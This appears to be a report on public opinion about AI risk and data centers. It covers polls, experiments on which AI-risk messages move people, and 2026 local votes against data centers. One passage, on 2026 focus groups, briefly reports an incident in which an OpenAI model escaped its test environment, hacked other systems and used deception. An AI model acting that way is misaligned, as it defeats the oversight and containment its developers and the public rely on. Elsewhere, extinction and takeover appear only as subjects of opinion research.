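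The 56% figure is less impressive when compared with others in the same exit poll. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. Because most voters gave each subject that rating, it does little to distinguish between the subjects.

TrueDot also tested the wording directly by randomly splitting its sample in half. Its interviewers asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some".

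Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, and chance differences between two groups of nearly a thousand people would rarely exceed about five points, so the wording must have caused the 24-point gap. Asking how much something mattered suggests that it did, and many people politely agree. The 33% may be too low, though, since a yes-or-no question can lead people to say no to a small influence that they would have graded as "some". NBC's question, like the first version, had voters grade an influence, so a screening question might have lowered its 56% a good deal as well.

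The wording also combined two subjects that voters may see differently. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. A voter who resented a utility bill and one who feared machines escaping human control could give NBC the same answer. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it that people could see and vote against. The worry about bills supports his conclusion. Opponents of data centers won nearly everywhere on local ballots, but those results don't show how voters rank data centers against other concerns, because a town can vote on a building without weighing it against the price of groceries.

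These polls can show what voters said influenced their votes, but they cannot establish what actually did. That would require recording the same people's choices before and after they learned a candidate's position, or running an experiment that varied the position.

### Differences between parties

In the United States, concern about AI has become less partisan. When Pew first asked in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%. The parties differed more over whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did. That gap may have had a lot to do with which party held the White House.

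Republicans also trust business more. In the Bentley survey, 35% of them trusted companies to use AI responsibly, more than any other political group, but that was down from 41% a year earlier, the largest fall of any group. Senior congressional staff from both parties expected AI to matter little in the midterms. In the Punchbowl News poll, 7% of Democratic staffers and 5% of Republican staffers put AI or data centers among voters' top three concerns.

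In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. This limits the effect of concern about AI on a general election, since voters who want stricter rules but see no difference between the parties have no reason to switch. Either party could still claim the issue, and polls taken before then may be a poor guide to opinion afterwards.

### Other countries

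The 2023 jump also happened outside the United States. The polling company Ipsos asks people in around 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The average share who said yes rose from 39% in its 2022 report to 52% in its 2023 report. The set of countries changed slightly between reports, but not enough to account for the rise.

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, the United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were more concerned than excited, at 50% each. South Korea's share was 16%. The median was 34%, and a median of 42% were equally concerned and excited. South Koreans use AI heavily and know about it, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they worry less than Americans. Low concern in other countries won't necessarily rise to American levels, since France and West Germany stayed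 far apart on nuclear power for decades.

In Britain the change is clearer in what people want from government. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a national sample what would make them more comfortable with AI, and the share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62% in the winter of 2022–23 to 72% in late 2024. This is close to a policy demand, but "laws" is too general for a minister to act on, and choosing an item from a list takes much less effort than asking a member of Parliament for it.

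### What the news covered

Researchers have counted news stories about AI for years, and their counts show that journalists were writing about specific harms long before ChatGPT. This does not fit well with the idea that news coverage moved from abstract danger to specific harms and public concern followed.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used paid online workers to label passages about AI published in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. In the later years, worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs all grew. The abstract fear of losing control and the fear about jobs, one of the most concrete, therefore rose together, as they have in recent polls. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan,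 Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks in more specific terms.

Coverage in those years also focused heavily on companies. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles from six British news outlets and linked nearly 60% of them to an industry product, announcement or initiative. A story that begins with a product launch names a company that a grievance could target, but it seldom describes anyone being harmed. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, and concluded that coverage became more critical over the 2010s.

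*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorts the harms that news outlets in 27 countries reported after ChatGPT's release into six groups. Broad social harms appeared most often, followed by legal and rights-related harms, then unsafe content and effects on thinking. Existential risk, which includes extinction, came fifth, and environmental harm came last. The ranking depends on how the researchers drew the groups, since a wide category such as social harms will collect more stories than a narrow one. Counting stories also gives a brief item on a data breach the same weight as a front-page story about human extinction.

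The subject changes quickly. Environmental harms such as electricity and water use came near the bottom of that ranking, but within two years data centers were a theme of American campaign advertising. Kasperson and colleagues would expect alarm to follow publicity, but testing that for AI would require monthly story counts and monthly polls over the same period. Pew asks its question once a year, too seldom to tell whether the stories or the worry came first.

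## Experiments on which AI risks move people

Experiments can show whether news about AI causes worry or only accompanies it, which polls and counts of news stories cannot. The researcher decides who reads what and then compares the groups. The results matter to campaigners on AI risk, who disagree about whether to warn people of extinction or talk to them about AI's effects on jobs and children.

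### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

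They divided each set of participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

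The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone.

| Belief | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
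| AI can cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms is the May result, in which people who had read about extinction thought those harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Judging from the published figures, the June results are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, but not with one as large as in May. In February, by contrast, reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of present harms. That fits the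 general change of mood in YouGov's 2025 polls.

Participants in June also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as having about equal impact, which is odd if they pictured a catastrophe as anything like the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show that people think one outcome is vastly worse than another.

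This result shows only that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people noticeably less worried about bias or lost jobs soon afterwards. Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, and an experiment on individual readers would not detect it.

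### Which messages people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which messages about AI risks would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (chiefly extinction). Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

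In maximum difference scaling, pollsters show people several messages and ask which is most compelling and which is least. This prevents people from rating everything highly, but it yields only comparisons. Suppose Ruth sees messages about layoffs, a child attached to a chatbot, a homemade virus and extinction, and picks the child as most compelling and extinction as least. Her answer doesn't show whether she would sign a petition about children and chatbots. She may also have found the extinction message compelling, since she had to put something last.

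Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by the three about children, which all did about equally well. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as least persuasive, though mental health scored low because of one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist. Extinction came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it was the worst theme in every group.

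Although the jobs messages succeeded, people in focus groups seldom connected the danger to their own job with politics. They cared a great deal about work, but many thought it was up to them to retrain. Felstiner and colleagues would expect few complaints from people who blame themselves.

### Why might extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. A book title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) might therefore catch people's attention and then lose it.

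People also underestimate exponential growth. One grain on the first square of a chessboard, doubled on each square after it, becomes more than nine quintillion grains on the last. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development depend on the same kind of growth, so they can seem unrealistic to people who expect change to be linear.

The last reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with things that relate to their own lives. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest comparisons come from films.

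The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work in other fields and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI. Death avoidance is the weakest of the three explanations. It predicts that people will reject the message, yet participants in the Zurich experiments who read about catastrophe moved toward believing it. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants thought preventing extinction should be a priority and receive far more of society's resources. The campaign for a nuclear freeze also drew enormous crowds with a message about mass death.

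Trippenbach and colleagues explain the nuclear case by noting that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered firebombed cities. This reconciles the case with the self-reference effect but not with the death-avoidance theory, because a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of death as forcefully as any warning about AI. A simpler explanation is that people find AI extinction improbable, as the June ratings suggest, and prefer to act on dangers they think are real.

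The test also recorded only what people said would move them, over two days in one country. It used three messages per theme, so one poorly written message could make a persuasive theme look weak. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which runs campaigns on AI risk. Their affiliations might have made them want messages about extinction to do well. But before the test, Seismic had already published a report recommending an approach based on everyday concerns, so the result also supported its own advice.

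### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, summarizes the trial. Each participant read about one harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act.

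The extinction theme did worst in both countries. That agreement is more convincing because the tests used different methods, with one asking people to choose between messages and the other assigning them something to read. The jobs theme did much worse in Britain than in the United States. The American test did not include the environment, the theme that moved Britons most, so we can't tell whether it would have done best there too.

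More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers the whole trial. It would help most to know how many signed after reading about each harm, compared with people who read about none. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab named AI safety campaigners as the intended users of its results and planned to measure both intentions and actions such as signing.

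The risks that alarm people may also differ from those that make them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, cites the same lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the subject most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

### What happens when people hear the full argument

A headline or a single sentence is a poor test of an argument that takes time to explain. Two studies from 2026 gave people more of the argument. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it, and found that it makes little difference. To check that reading could change people's minds at all, they also assigned a group of Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and analyzed the answers of the 97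 who passed a comprehension test.

After reading the articles, these people were much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change, favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result for views on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This is surprising given the subject of the articles, but the questions on control differed before and after, which would have made a change harder to detect.

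This group became more negative about AI, but the reading hardly changed how much responsibility they assigned to developers or users when AI did harm. However, the scenarios were far removed from extinction, involving harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers only with its own earlier ones. Some of the shift may have come from participants guessing, after reading three warnings, what the researchers expected. Comparing them with the 718 other participants who read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions would have been a stronger test.

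The other study had no comparison group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

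The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven wide bands and the median moved up by one band. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

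These figures are weak evidence about the general public. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from politeness toward the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the measured shift is too large.

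Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but the pattern resembles the one Hohenemser and Renn described, in which opinion after nuclear accidents changed most among people who had no settled view.

### A real incident as evidence

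The consultancy Engagious tried to build a message that combined present and future dangers. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July they heard that they should take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

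In August, the consultants replaced the executives with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

The comparison is loose, since different people heard the two scripts and the consultants changed other passages as well. It fits part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. If so, extinction may do badly in message tests mostly because it lacks examples, and its ranking could change as incidents accumulate. Warnings of extinction may still move people in some cases, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*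 appeared after a week of them in September 2026.

Focus group participants in July supported all six of the proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". A campaign may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to win their support for measures against it. However, people can support a policy in a focus group without giving anything up, and the polls already showed that agreement with AI rules is widespread but weakly held.

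### Should campaigners try to raise salience?

Trippenbach and colleagues want to make AI matter more to voters by talking about jobs, children and relationships. They argue that as long as few voters care about an issue, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves, and AI companies have the stronger lobby. They add that years of extinction warnings have not created public pressure, and that even Google searches on the subject have stayed rare.

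Their plan depends on what they call spillover. A law written after a teenager's suicide could require companies to test a chatbot before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. Those requirements, and the officials hired to enforce them, could later cover a model that might help somebody build a weapon. The researchers compare this to how separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They concede that the plan could fail if legislators stop at age limits for chatbots or companies dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

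Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes the opposing case in *Seductive Salience*. He does not mention the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, but he starts from a similar observation. They found that people, especially those who are less well off and distrust institutions, see AI as one part of a system that is making life harder. They regard this as an opening, while Leicht sees it as a danger because a policy tied to a wider grievance will rise and fall with it.

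If a recession unrelated to AI raises unemployment, voters who have heard for years that AI takes jobs will blame AI, and politicians will offer whatever fits their existing platform. The resulting law might pass because of the economy and do nothing about dangerous models. Leicht thinks rules for the most advanced AI need to be especially precise, because heavy-handed ones could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. His example of what goes wrong is the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom AI safety campaigners had courted. He considers it ineffective, with almost no chance of passing.

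Leicht sees a role for salience on some issues, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work, which he thinks would never pass without it. He also thinks it is good for blocking policies, as when a coalition that agreed on little else defeated the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The coalition then split over what to do instead. For safety rules and treaties, he would have industry and its critics negotiate quietly before the public takes an interest. It troubles him that this delays the public's say, but he thinks elected officials should have a chance to produce something that voters can then judge.

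Leicht's plan is weakest on why companies would compromise. He tells them that populist laws will be worse than anything they could negotiate now, but that threat is only credible if somebody is drawing public attention to the issue. The forum post on the British trial makes the more general objection that money usually wins political fights unless they are prominent enough for votes to decide them.

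The nuclear and genetic engineering cases offer evidence for both sides. The complaint about warm water and other damage at Calvert Cliffs led to environmental reviews for every American reactor, which is the kind of spillover Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. By contrast, the StarLink recall led only to a narrow change in how regulators approved crops. Rosa's polling analysis suggested that opposition to American reactors in the early 1980s followed fear of nuclear weapons. If so, energy policy was exposed to the unrelated moods that worry Leicht.

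Others want the public to give more weight to catastrophe itself. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't treat the issue as important enough. He thinks the public could have more influence than the companies because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. In the experiments, people who read or hear the argument for catastrophic risk do tend to move toward it. There is much less evidence that they then give the issue higher priority, and in Jain's poll fear of extinction hardly affected how much priority people gave it.

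A better trial could test the spillover claim by randomly assigning people to read about a child harmed by a chatbot, about catastrophe, about both in that order, or about neither. Researchers would then offer everyone two real petitions, one for age limits on chatbots and one for independent testing of the most powerful models, and contact them again a month later. If people who read only about the child signed the second petition more often than people who read about neither, everyday harms would be building support for broader safeguards. If they signed only the first petition more often, that would favor the skeptics.

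Leicht's claim about precision concerns legislatures, so trials of individual readers cannot test it. A researcher could instead compare AI laws on subjects voters care about with laws on subjects they ignore, and count how many in each group provide for testing, audits or liability and how many are mainly symbolic. Researchers could also check whether support for AI rules rises with unemployment in places where employers hardly use AI. If it does, people are blaming AI for economic problems it did not cause.

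## Votes and local campaigns against data centers

Electricity bills raise the same attribution problem, since they go up for many reasons and people may blame a data center for the whole increase. But people have done more than object to data centers in surveys and experiments. In 2026, residents of dozens of American towns collected signatures, sued and voted against specific data centers, and a few towns also removed officials who had approved them.

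### How Wilmington, Ohio, came to vote

Amazon wants to build a $4 billion data center on 471 acres beside homes and farmland in Wilmington, a city of just under 13,000 people. For most of 2025, hardly anyone there knew about the plan. The parties had signed nondisclosure agreements, which the county's port authority, a public development agency, said would keep valuable information from competitors. The plan became public that November, when the school board approved the terms of a tax deal under which Amazon would pay 30% of its normal property taxes for 30 years. WYSU's *Amazon proposes $4B data center in Wilmington, seeks tax abatement* (2025) quotes a resident, Kelsey Swindler, complaining that by then the city had already annexed the land, rezoned it and added data centers to its rules.

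The secrecy gave residents a grievance before construction began. They also worried about water, electricity, noise and the safety of the wastewater. Jessica Sharp, who lives about 200 feet from the site and had moved in a few months earlier, heard about the plan from a neighbor and began organizing. Officials could point out that Amazon would pay the household rate for water plus a fee, and would finance local infrastructure upgrades. They expected it to become one of the city's five largest private sources of income tax. But the city had already made several of the main decisions about the project they were defending.

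In February 2026 the council voted 5 to 2 to rezone another four parcels, totaling about 545 acres, for a second developer, Ardent Technologies (WHIO). The county's planners had advised waiting (WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*). Sharp's group responded with a petition, for which about 45 volunteers collected 1,529 signatures in about 25 days, and the rezoning went onto the November ballot (WCPO's *Wilmington voters to decide the fate of industrial rezoning for data centers*).

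The dispute over Amazon's site went to court instead. Residents sued in May, arguing that the city had not given proper notice of its hearings. In July a federal judge ordered the city to redo three ordinances. The families had by then spent $54,000 on lawyers, according to WYSO's *Federal judge* (2026). The council then unanimously passed the Amazon rezoning again. This time it used an emergency clause, which puts an ordinance into effect at once and can make a referendum harder, and another resident sued, as WCPO reported. In September the Ohio Supreme Court kept another measure to restrict data centers off the city's ballot (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

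On November 3, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the four rezonings for Ardent, though Lundry notes that the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The vote did not affect Amazon's site, which had started the dispute. Three weeks later, the city was considering a 20-year agreement to reserve water and sewer capacity for the site, according to Shakur (2026), *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*.

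### Getting a question onto the ballot

Elsewhere, too, local officials resisted petitions and judges had to decide whether people could vote. In April the village council of Ashville, Ohio, used an emergency clause to approve terms with the developer EdgeConneX, including an exemption from the village's moratorium on data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures for a referendum in May, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village to send their petition to the county elections board (Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*). Sivaraman (2026) reported that Ohio councils must now give specific reasons when they use such a clause. Ashville voters rejected the deal by about 80%.

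The council in Trenton, Ohio, refused a petition because fewer than a tenth of all registered voters had signed it. A court ordered a vote anyway, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. Trenton banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. The ban applies only within the city, and Halloran (2026) reported in *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center* that Amazon might take its project to neighboring townships, one of which does not control its own zoning.

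In Independence, Missouri, opponents of tax breaks for a data center began collecting signatures the morning after a council meeting that lasted more than five and a half hours. The city rejected their petition three times, and three residents sued (KCUR 2026).

Petitioners had little trouble finding support. Angela Huffman, a farmer who runs a national group opposed to corporate concentration in agriculture, read in June about a gas plant proposed to power a data center beside Upper Sandusky, Ohio. She and other organizers found that people "already knew about the issue" and only needed to sign. Five months later, nearly 77% of the city's voters chose to ban data centers, and the developer said it respected the outcome, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). In Urbana, Ohio, the woman who started the petition for a city ban was already the county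 organizer for Conserve Ohio, which wants a statewide ban (WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026)).

Conserve Ohio did less well with its own petition. A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Yet the statewide campaign was nearly 343,000 signatures short at its July deadline and is now aiming for 2027 (Henry, *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*). It had only about three months to collect more than 400,000 signatures, so the failure is better evidence of the campaign's organization than of public opinion.

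### What data centers do to household bills

A data center can push up household bills. It competes for a limited supply of electricity, which raises the price for everyone buying from the same market. It may also need new power lines and plants, and the utility may spread their cost over all its customers. But a new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown faster since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases.

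That result comes mostly from years when many grids had capacity to spare. The market that serves Ohio, Virginia, New Jersey and ten other states has since run short. It holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available, and the 2025–26 auction cost $14.7 billion. The market's independent monitor reran the auction without existing and forecast data centers, and attributed $9.3 billion of that to them. Utilities pass these costs on to households across the region, so a town that votes down a data center still pays for those built elsewhere.

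Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's research commission concluded in 2024 that existing electricity rates charged data centers fairly for the costs they caused. It also estimated that rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The $30 Ruth blamed on her local data center is within that range, but the range is a forecast for one utility many years ahead.

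The most quoted figures are harder to interpret. Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. That is the largest increase, measured from a year when the pandemic had depressed prices, and wholesale electricity is only part of a household's bill. She also cites Cornell researchers who found that operators pay for only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. This suggests that other customers cover much of the rest, but it doesn't show how much each household pays.

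Nobody has a reliable national figure for data centers' effect on household electric bills, and it probably varies a great deal between regions. Even so, Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data center would raise their electric bill. In a Consumer Reports survey, about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their bill had gone up, and many of them must live nowhere near a data center. According to TechYes' *Ai data center opposition*, Tony Reames, a former Department of Energy official, called data centers a "bogey man" for those bills, though he also thought they were getting "sweetheart deals" on wholesale power.

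### How fast opposition grew

Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed building a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, and it is much faster than any change in the long-running polls on AI in general.

The level of opposition is less certain than the trend because it depends on the question asked. In the Gallup poll from March, seven in ten opposed a data center in their area, well before Politico's figure reached 50%. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), only 44% said they would welcome one nearby, but those who would not welcome one may not oppose it either.

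Local rejections were common before most of this rise. By December 2025 the city council of Chandler, Arizona, had unanimously rejected a data center that former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for in person. The lender Blue Owl Capital had pulled out of a $10 billion project in Michigan, partly over concerns about the local township, according to The American Prospect (2025). Opponents or developers stopped at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*. Such totals overstate how much building the opposition prevented, because developers propose more sites than they expect to use and can move a blocked project to another town. In July the developer QTS dropped its last appeal over the Digital Gateway, a planned 2,100-acre complex beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, Tom's Hardware reported. Residents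 had fought the project in court for years.

### Candidates and moratoriums

In November 2025, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after campaigns in which electricity costs were a major theme, and took two seats on the Georgia commission that sets power rates. Data centers were an issue in all three states, but the candidates campaigned mostly against high bills. New Jersey had some of the steepest price rises in the country, although Virginia had far more data centers.

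The primaries of 2026 are better evidence about data centers, because the candidates in each race belonged to the same party. In Oldham County, Kentucky, the Republican official who had led the effort for a local moratorium won his primary with 82% of the vote. Two Republican colleagues who had voted against the moratorium faced challengers; one lost and the other narrowly won (WVXU, *The fight over data centers was front and center*, 2026). In Michigan's August primaries, at least 14 opponents of data centers beat supporters, with such wins in both parties, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

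By the autumn, candidates for Congress and governor were also campaigning against data centers. Politico counted 579 advertisements mentioning data centers in close races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate race while calling for the state to end its sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

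Supporters of data centers also had money and allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms and that many unions backed data centers for the construction jobs. PBS reported that President Trump continued to defend data centers and said he would "absolutely want" one if he were a mayor or governor. In October he encouraged developers to pay host communities a "dividend".

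Governments mostly responded with pauses. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, approved the first statewide moratorium, which lasts a year and covers the largest new data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted new connections to the grid until an audit was finished. Legislators in at least a dozen states filed moratorium bills. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and Congress did not pass one. In September, the House passed a much milder measure asking states to consider protecting customers from higher bills, but it failed in the Senate.

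### The 47 measures of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers on November 3, including 21 in Ohio. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes. Its median share was 77%, counting each measure equally regardless of the number of voters. Voters rejected data centers even where a "yes" would have allowed them, so a tendency to vote "yes" cannot alone explain the results.

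Other counts differ. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, found that restrictions won on 40 of 41 measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ballotpedia's list includes a Kansas measure on battery storage. The figure of 47 comes from Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which used unofficial counts. It also includes rules requiring a public vote if their backers wrote them to stop a data center.

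Lundry sorted the results by type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory question on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
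| Procedural rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of the 430 voters rejected a measure requiring an outside review and a public hearing before the town could approve large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average for procedural rules is 57%. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but are divided over a procedure. Different towns voted on different types of measure, though, so some of the gap may come from differences between the towns.

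A Stockton University poll in New Jersey avoids that problem because the same voters answered all three questions. They split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town.

The 47 places are not a random sample, because measures reached the ballot where somebody had organized, a developer had made a proposal or a council had acted. Their votes were still close to national opinion, with 76% of respondents in the CBS News exit poll opposing a data center in their community. This suggests that organizers weren't succeeding only because they had chosen unusually hostile towns, but the poll didn't measure how people elsewhere would vote after a developer had campaigned for its project.

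### Why people opposed them

Dislike of AI probably explains only part of the opposition. General concern about AI barely changed between 2025 and 2026 in Pew's polls, while opposition to nearby data centers almost doubled in Politico's. In the TrueDot poll, harms from AI ranked behind bills and level with strain on the grid. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Huffman said she opposed neither AI nor development in general.

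The cost of living better explains why opposition grew when it did, and it accounts for the importance of bills in the TrueDot poll. It explains the New Jersey results less well. A shared electricity market spreads costs across a region, so a voter concerned only about bills would have little reason to mind a data center in town more than one fifty miles away. The 13-point difference between the state and the town must come mostly from effects that depend on distance, such as noise, traffic and the loss of farmland.

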